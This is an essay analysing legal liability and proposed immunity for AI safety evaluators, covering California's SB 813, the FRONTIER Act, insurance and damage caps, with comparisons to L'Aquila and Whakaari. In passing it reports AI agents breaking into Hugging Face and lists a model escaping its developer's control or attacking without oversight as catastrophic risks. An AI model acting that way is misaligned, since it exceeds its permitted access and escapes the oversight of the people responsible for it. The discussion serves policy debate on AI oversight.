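Public records show more about how developers affect evidence than about what evaluators leave out of their own reports. METR has published statements about redactions, and Longpre and colleagues have described account suspensions, but neither source shows which tests an evaluator decided not to run or what it cut before the developer saw a draft. If an evaluator does hold back, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it feared a lawsuit or losing its access.

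Credit ratings are easier to study than AI evaluations because the agencies issued thousands under both the old law and the new one, on much the same scale. AI evaluators have published far fewer reports, on different models and with different levels of access, so a simple comparison of reports before and after a change in the law would reveal little about its effect.

A better method would be for evaluators to record their own estimate of the chance of harm before any lawyer or developer sees the draft, and to leave a sealed copy with an outside body. Researchers could later compare the estimates with the published wording and see whether the gap was wider for evaluators who faced more legal risk. But a claimant in an American lawsuit could demand the sealed estimates, so the evaluators who most fear being sued would have the most reason to refuse to take part.

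## Which legal protections do evaluators have, and which have been proposed?

No American law in force appears to protect private AI evaluators from lawsuits by people harmed by an AI system. A bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July 2026 would stop almost anyone harmed in an AI catastrophe from suing a licensed evaluator. A developer could still sue over a false alarm. State lawmakers have mostly considered whether an audit should protect the developer.

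### Protecting the developer or the auditor

Suppose the geologist reports that the rock face above the village is stable, and it then falls. A law could let the quarry use her report to defeat the villagers' claim, or it could stop the villagers from suing the geologist. The first protection would give the quarry more reason to press her for a favourable report, and villagers who could not sue the quarry would have more reason to sue her. The second, on its own, would leave the quarry's liability unchanged. If lawmakers granted both, the villagers might have nobody to sue.

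Both kinds of proposal come from the idea that government-licensed private organisations should check AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who proposed "regulatory markets" in which developers would have to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Dean Ball argued for a version called "private governance", which a nonprofit named Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters think that legislators understand the technology less well than the companies building it, and that rules written in advance cannot keep up. Recent laws and bills call the private checkers independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

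### What evaluators can already rely on

An evaluator's main protection against lawsuits by victims is the difficulty of proving duty, breach and causation. Working through a company or nonprofit also protects the founders' savings, because a claimant can normally reach only the organisation's assets. But a claimant can still sue individuals for their own carelessness.

Evaluators' protections against developers are the voluntary safe harbours that some companies offer and, in California, a law against lawsuits meant to silence critics. Since 1992, that law has let a defendant ask a judge to dismiss a claim early if it arises from speech on a public issue. The claimant must then show a realistic chance of winning, and normally pays the defendant's legal fees if the judge dismisses it. Judge Breyer applied this law to X's contract claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The law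 would help an evaluator much less in a dispute over a confidentiality agreement, because the developer could more easily show that it might win.

### How California's SB 813 changed

According to AI Frontiers, the 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. An injured person could then have lost a claim because the developer was certified, even if the certifier had missed an obvious danger.

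SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, contains no liability shield. It covers lawsuits alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm. In these cases, the fact that someone has performed an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AI Frontiers reported that SB 813 had failed, but the bill became law without the shield.

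This wording gives developers little new, since a Californian judge would probably have let a jury hear about a serious audit anyway. It also refers to performing an audit and does not mention passing one. If a developer had ignored an auditor's criticism of its safeguards, the hospital patient's husband could use the audit against the developer.

SB 813 does not mention the auditor's own liability. Ordinary negligence law would govern a claim against an auditor, and the rule on audit evidence would not apply, because such a claim does not concern the development, modification or use of a model. SB 813 may slightly increase auditors' exposure, because a developer that cites an audit in its defence will usually have to explain how it relied on the audit, and a claimant who sues the auditor under section 324A often needs to prove that reliance.

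The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs and how they can lose that status. The grounds for losing it that the agency must consider include conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Developers may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

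Losing IVO status would be a mild punishment for a careless auditor. SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO, so the auditor could keep working without the title.

### Connecticut and Illinois

In the spring of 2026, Connecticut's legislature created a pilot that lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help companies in court but not shield them entirely, AI Frontiers reported. As in California, this help goes to the company that commissions the check. Virginia has told a state commission to study the IVO model.

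Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2028. A compulsory audit somewhat strengthens an injured person's case against the auditor, because the developer legally needs the audit. Similarly, the kit aircraft in the English case *Perrett* could not legally fly until an inspector had approved it. But an annual audit of a company does not clear a particular model for release, so an auditor in Illinois will usually have less control over the danger than that inspector had.

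Evaluators have immunity only where a legislature or court has granted it. If a statute requires or encourages audits without mentioning auditors' liability, auditors remain subject to ordinary negligence law.

### The immunity in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill, contains an explicit immunity. Its July text would require the biggest AI developers to hire an IVO licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The requirement would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

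The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety policies and practices reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO could therefore approve a fairly dangerous model if it thought the model useful enough. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree about that, which is one reason not to let juries second-guess their judgments.

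Section 5(q) would make an IVO "immune from suit and liability" under federal and state law if it held a licence at the time of its assessment. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's lead sponsors, covers section 5 in some detail but omits the immunity.

The immunity would cover every claim for loss connected with "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model the IVO had assessed. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and must meet the same threshold as in California's SB 53, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving help with a biological or cyber weapon beyond what was publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's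 control.

The immunity would also bar claims by people other than the victims. If a developer compensated the victims, it could not make a careless IVO pay part of the compensation, because the developer's claim would also arise out of the catastrophe. An investor whose shares collapsed after the disaster could not sue the IVO for the same reason.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act, a 2005 law that protects companies supplying vaccines and similar products in a public health emergency. A claimant has to prove that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. Congress specified that this is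 a stricter test than negligence or recklessness.

Even a case like Brumadinho might not meet this test. Prosecutors say that TÜV SÜD's engineers declared the dam stable although they knew its safety factor was too low. If that is true, the engineers had no factual justification, but their lawyers could argue that trying to keep a client was not a "wrongful purpose". The exception also does not cover property damage, so a company whose factory had been destroyed could not use it even if the IVO had lied.

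The FRONTIER Act would also require the claimant to prove both the misconduct and its causal link to the injury by clear and convincing evidence. A 70 per cent chance that a better report would have stopped the release is enough in an ordinary negligence case, but probably not under the Act.

An IVO would have a further defence if it had acted consistently with its obligations under section 5 and with the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations, because a judge would then have to find that it had not committed willful misconduct. An IVO that knowingly misled the government could not use this defence, because section 5 forbids knowing misrepresentations and omissions. An IVO that ran its approved tests while privately doubting that they still worked would have a better chance of using it. Its duty to correct an earlier favourable finding would begin only when it determined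 that the finding was no longer valid, and it would then have seven days to send the government a new report.

The bill also limits discovery, the process by which each side obtains the other's documents. The claimant could get nothing from the IVO until the IVO had had a chance to request dismissal and the judge had ruled on any request. This would spare IVOs the expense of answering hopeless claims. But before seeing any of the IVO's emails, a claimant would have to explain what the IVO knew, and in the Brumadinho case an internal email is among the most important evidence. The IVO's reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the developer could redact the public versions. So a claimant would probably depend on a whistleblower or a government investigation to find out what the IVO knew.

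Finally, the claimant could sue only in a federal court, which would mostly apply the law of the state where the alleged misconduct took place. For an IVO based in San Francisco, that would usually be California law, wherever the victims lived.

### Who and what the immunity leaves out

The immunity would not apply to the death of one hospital patient, because a single death is far below the catastrophic threshold. Her husband could sue a licensed IVO for ordinary negligence. If the same mistake had contributed to 60 deaths, the families could sue only if they could prove willful misconduct.

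One reason to protect evaluators only from the largest disasters is that an evaluator can insure itself against one family's claim but probably not against thousands. But a sharp threshold creates odd incentives after a disaster. An IVO's lawyers would want to show that more than 50 people had been seriously hurt, and the victims' lawyers would want to show that fewer had. The IVO would also have to argue that the risk had been foreseeable, as the bill's definition requires, which would be awkward if it had reported no serious risk.

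Evaluators without a licence would get no immunity. Section 4(c) would require a wider group of developers, including some with just over $50 million in revenue, to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety policies. These auditors would not need a licence, and neither would an academic with an ordinary account or an embedded evaluator working under a voluntary agreement. After a catastrophe, victims who could not sue the licensed IVO would have more reason to sue one of the unlicensed evaluators.

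METR could apply for a licence, but the Under Secretary would first have to find that it had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The social ties METR has disclosed might make its independence harder to demonstrate.

It is unclear whether an IVO's immunity covers its subcontractors. An IVO might hire a small laboratory to test whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen. The laboratory would argue that it shared the immunity because, under section 5(d), a subcontractor "shall stand in the place of" the IVO. Victims would reply that this provision is headed "pass-through of obligations", and that section 5(q) protects only organisations with a licence. The victims have the better reading. If a court accepted it, a small specialist could be the only evaluator they could sue over a catastrophe, and the one least able to pay.

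The bill does not mention an IVO's employees either. A senior staff member would have to sign each report and certify that it was accurate and left out nothing material. Victims could argue that the immunity covers the organisation but not the person who signed. The PREP Act avoids this problem by expressly protecting a company's officials and employees. Section 5(q) also would not stop a prosecution, because it concerns claims for loss.

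The most important gap is that a developer could sue an IVO over a false alarm. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order. A developer earning $40 billion a year takes in about $5 billion in that time. If the alarm proved false, the immunity would not apply, because no catastrophic risk would have materialised.

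The IVO would still have reasonable defences. American courts generally protect people from defamation claims over statements the law required them to make, and the IVO could say that the Secretary's order had caused the loss. But the developer could argue that the IVO had broken its contract by testing carelessly. Because the bill would remove most victims' claims but leave the developer's, a self-interested evaluator would need to see a higher risk before giving a warning.

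Since 1992, federal law has protected American banks from being sued by their customers for reporting suspicious transactions to the government. A similar provision in the FRONTIER Act could protect an IVO that referred a danger in good faith.

### Where the bill stands

H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he also hoped to add rules on containing models.

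Trahan has since rewritten the bill. She released a summary of the new version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan has said that they are still talking (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The July text would have stopped states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers, while the new version leaves stronger state laws in place. After such a large change, the immunity may not survive in its original form. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

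Two rival proposals would change who tests AI models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If that approval depended on an IVO's report, victims could more easily argue that the IVO had controlled the danger. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. If those evaluators failed to give a warning, victims who sued would probably face the discretionary function exception, which already protects federal weather forecasters.

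### Should evaluators have immunity?

The best argument for immunity is that too few organisations might do the work without it. One catastrophe could lead to claims worth many times what any evaluator owns, so a sensible board might refuse to assess the most dangerous models, which most need assessing. Lord Steyn had a similar worry about ship surveyors in *Marc Rich*.

So far, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire have all agreed to work inside AI companies without statutory immunity. But none of them has yet had to certify under a federal law that a company's catastrophic risk is acceptable. Victims would be much more likely to sue over such a statement. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If good auditors refuse that work or demand indemnities that developers won't give, the case for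 immunity will be stronger.

Supporters could also argue that immunity would make reports more candid. An evaluator that thinks a model is fairly safe may avoid saying so clearly if victims could later quote it in court. But METR has already published such judgments without immunity. If an evaluator reports a danger, section 5(q) would not protect it from the developer's reaction.

The main objection to immunity is that it removes a reason for evaluators to be careful. This matters more when the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator, as it would under most IVO proposals. AI Frontiers calls this a key design flaw. The July bill would require rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure, but the developer would still choose its IVO.

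Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, replies that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke the licence if models the verifier had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe. The verifier could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. A verifier could therefore lose its licence over a fault that no competent evaluator would have found.

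Losing a licence would be a serious threat to a company that expected decades of work. But that threat would encourage an IVO to recommend every remedy it could think of, so that it could later show that it had recommended the right one. The threat would also depend on a regulator that the bill barely establishes. *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary's office, which would have 180 days to write all the required rules. The bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day for various breaches, but it sets no fine for an IVO that lies, so prosecutors would have to use the general law against false statements to federal agencies.

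The other objection is that victims would lose the right to sue the evaluator. They could still sue the developer, which would usually be much richer, and the lost claim might not be worth much. The smallest property disaster the bill covers is one that causes $1 billion of damage. If a court awarded the victims of such a disaster all of METR's roughly $71 million in commitments, they would recover about 7% of their losses.

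That calculation weakens the objection about compensation, but it also shows how little a lawsuit can deter an evaluator with few assets. An organisation that would go bankrupt paying $71 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $1 billion one.

In the PREP Act, Congress replaced the right to sue over injuries from emergency vaccines with a fund that compensates people without proof of fault. The fund has paid very few of the claims over COVID-19. The FRONTIER Act copies the PREP Act's immunity but not its fund, so victims of an AI catastrophe might get no compensation if the developer were also bankrupt.

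### Negligence, caps and insurance

The simplest alternative is to leave evaluators under ordinary negligence law. But without a settled standard of care, even a careful evaluator could face years of litigation before learning that it had done enough. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a list of minimum tests. A court could then treat skipping a test as careless, but could still fault an evaluator that ran them all mechanically.

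Some scholars of financial markets want auditors and credit rating agencies to be strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for a client's misconduct even if they had been careful. In theory this gives them the best incentives, because they bear the full cost of whatever they miss. Supporters usually add limits, such as a cap on the amount owed. Others prefer negligence combined with public oversight. Langenbucher, who reviews this debate, rejects strict liability for those who check AI. That seems right at present. If evaluators had to pay for dangers that no known test could reveal, they would have to charge for a risk they could not estimate, and many would stop working.

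A cap on ordinary negligence claims would avoid the FRONTIER Act's sharp threshold. In Germany, an auditor of a listed company owes that company at most 16 million euros for simple negligence, but there is no limit for gross negligence. A similar cap for AI evaluators would make the worst case insurable and still punish carelessness. The cap should be high enough to deter carelessness, because an evaluator that earned $5 million from a contract and could lose at most $1 million might rationally accept the risk.

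Insurance could also replace audits that developers arrange for themselves. An IVO may win more clients by approving an unsafe model. AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would assess the danger with their own money at risk and may have to pay for the damage if they approve such a model.

Insurers have inspected dangerous equipment since American companies began insuring steam boilers in the nineteenth century. AI is harder to insure because there are few past catastrophes to base a price on. An insurer that covers up to $1 billion also loses the same amount in a $2 billion disaster as in a $50 billion one, so it has no extra incentive to prevent the larger one. Insurers pay only when the developer is legally liable, so compulsory insurance would achieve little if victims couldn't win against developers. Insurers might also keep their findings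 secret, which would leave the public knowing less than it does from METR's redacted reports.

An insurer that inspects carelessly may face a claim. In 1964 the Supreme Court of Illinois held an insurer liable after a construction hoist it had inspected fell and killed several workers. The legislature later protected insurers from such lawsuits. Injured workers could still claim compensation from their employers without proving fault, so they lost less from this immunity than victims of an AI disaster might lose from the immunity in the FRONTIER Act.

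American nuclear law combines a liability cap with insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor buys as much private cover as it can and contributes to a common fund after a serious accident at any plant. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion. They also cover others who might be liable for the accident, including contractors. Congress could similarly require an AI developer's insurance to cover the organisations that evaluate its models. The developer's policy would then pay victims, so evaluators without much money could accept the work. An evaluator could still pay a fixed share of any claim caused by its own negligence, to give it a reason to be careful.

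The European Union's AI Act already requires private bodies that certify certain high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance, unless their government assumes the liability. The requirement doesn't cover most frontier testing, because developers don't need a certificate from such a body to release a general-purpose model.

### Transparency and accreditation

Langenbucher's proposal relies mainly on preventing bad evaluations. AI evaluators would have to publish their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and give each client a short certificate or score. They would also need accreditation and have to meet independence rules modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies. Inside the client company, a group resembling a board's audit committee would help lawyers, engineers and managers understand one another's findings.

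This would address some problems that damages cannot. If evaluators published their methods, other researchers could find a weak test before anyone was hurt, and over time courts could see what competent evaluators normally do. But accreditation doesn't guarantee good work. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body when it approved PIP's quality system. A compact score may also hide the reservations that readers most need.

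### L'Aquila and Whakaari under these rules

An immunity like the FRONTIER Act's would not have spared the L'Aquila scientists their trial, because the state prosecuted them. It would have had more effect on the families' claims for damages. De Bernardinis would have owed them nothing, because the earthquake killed far more than 50 people and his false statement about the tremors was careless but not shown to be deliberate. Victims of an AI disaster could still seek damages from the developer, but the L'Aquila families had nobody to sue for the earthquake itself.

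The appeal judges in L'Aquila applied something close to ordinary negligence, with the criminal standard of proof. They distinguished competent scientists from a careless official, which is what a negligence rule should do. But the scientists spent two years under six-year sentences before the judges cleared them. Clear professional standards for advising on earthquake risk might have prevented the convictions by giving the trial judge something to judge the scientists' conduct by.

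A cap on damages would have protected De Bernardinis from financial ruin, but the victims' families would have received less. With a limit of one million euros, for example, the relatives of the 13 people whose deaths the court attributed to him would have received about 77,000 euros per death. Compulsory insurance could have paid them more, though it could not have spared anyone a prison sentence. An insurer might also have asked who would speak to the press, and whether that person would wait until the experts had met.

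Transparency might have saved lives in L'Aquila. If the Civil Protection Department had published the hazard map, which showed the city in purple, and the experts' view that they could not rule out a strong earthquake, residents would have had good reason to keep going outside. A compact score, meaning a short official verdict, would have been dangerous, because "no danger" was in effect such a score. Accreditation would have changed little, since the scientists were already among Italy's leading experts. Langenbucher's idea of a committee between the specialists and the people who use their findings fits the case better, because De Bernardinis gave his interview before he had heard the specialists.

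The FRONTIER Act's immunity would not have covered the Whakaari eruption. Only 47 people were on the island, so the number killed or seriously injured could not have exceeded the Act's threshold of 50. The Act also would not have protected GNS from the charge it admitted, because that was a criminal charge over a risk to its pilots.

Ordinary negligence law and caps would have made little difference there, because New Zealand has largely abolished lawsuits for personal injury. Since 1974 a public scheme has compensated people injured in accidents, including foreign visitors, regardless of fault. New Zealand therefore gives almost everyone the protection from injury claims that the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs, but it also compensates the victims, and its regulators prosecute organisations that carelessly expose people to danger.

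An insurer could have helped at Whakaari by refusing to cover the tours without the expert assessment that nobody had requested from GNS. New Zealand's compensation scheme may have weakened the incentive to do so, because insurers expect few injury claims under it. The law also forbids insurance against health and safety fines, so GNS had to pay its own fine.

GNS was already the country's official volcano monitor, so accrediting it would have given tourists no new information. Publishing its methods would have helped them only slightly, because few people read technical documents before a day trip. A map of GNS's own exclusion zones would have been more useful.
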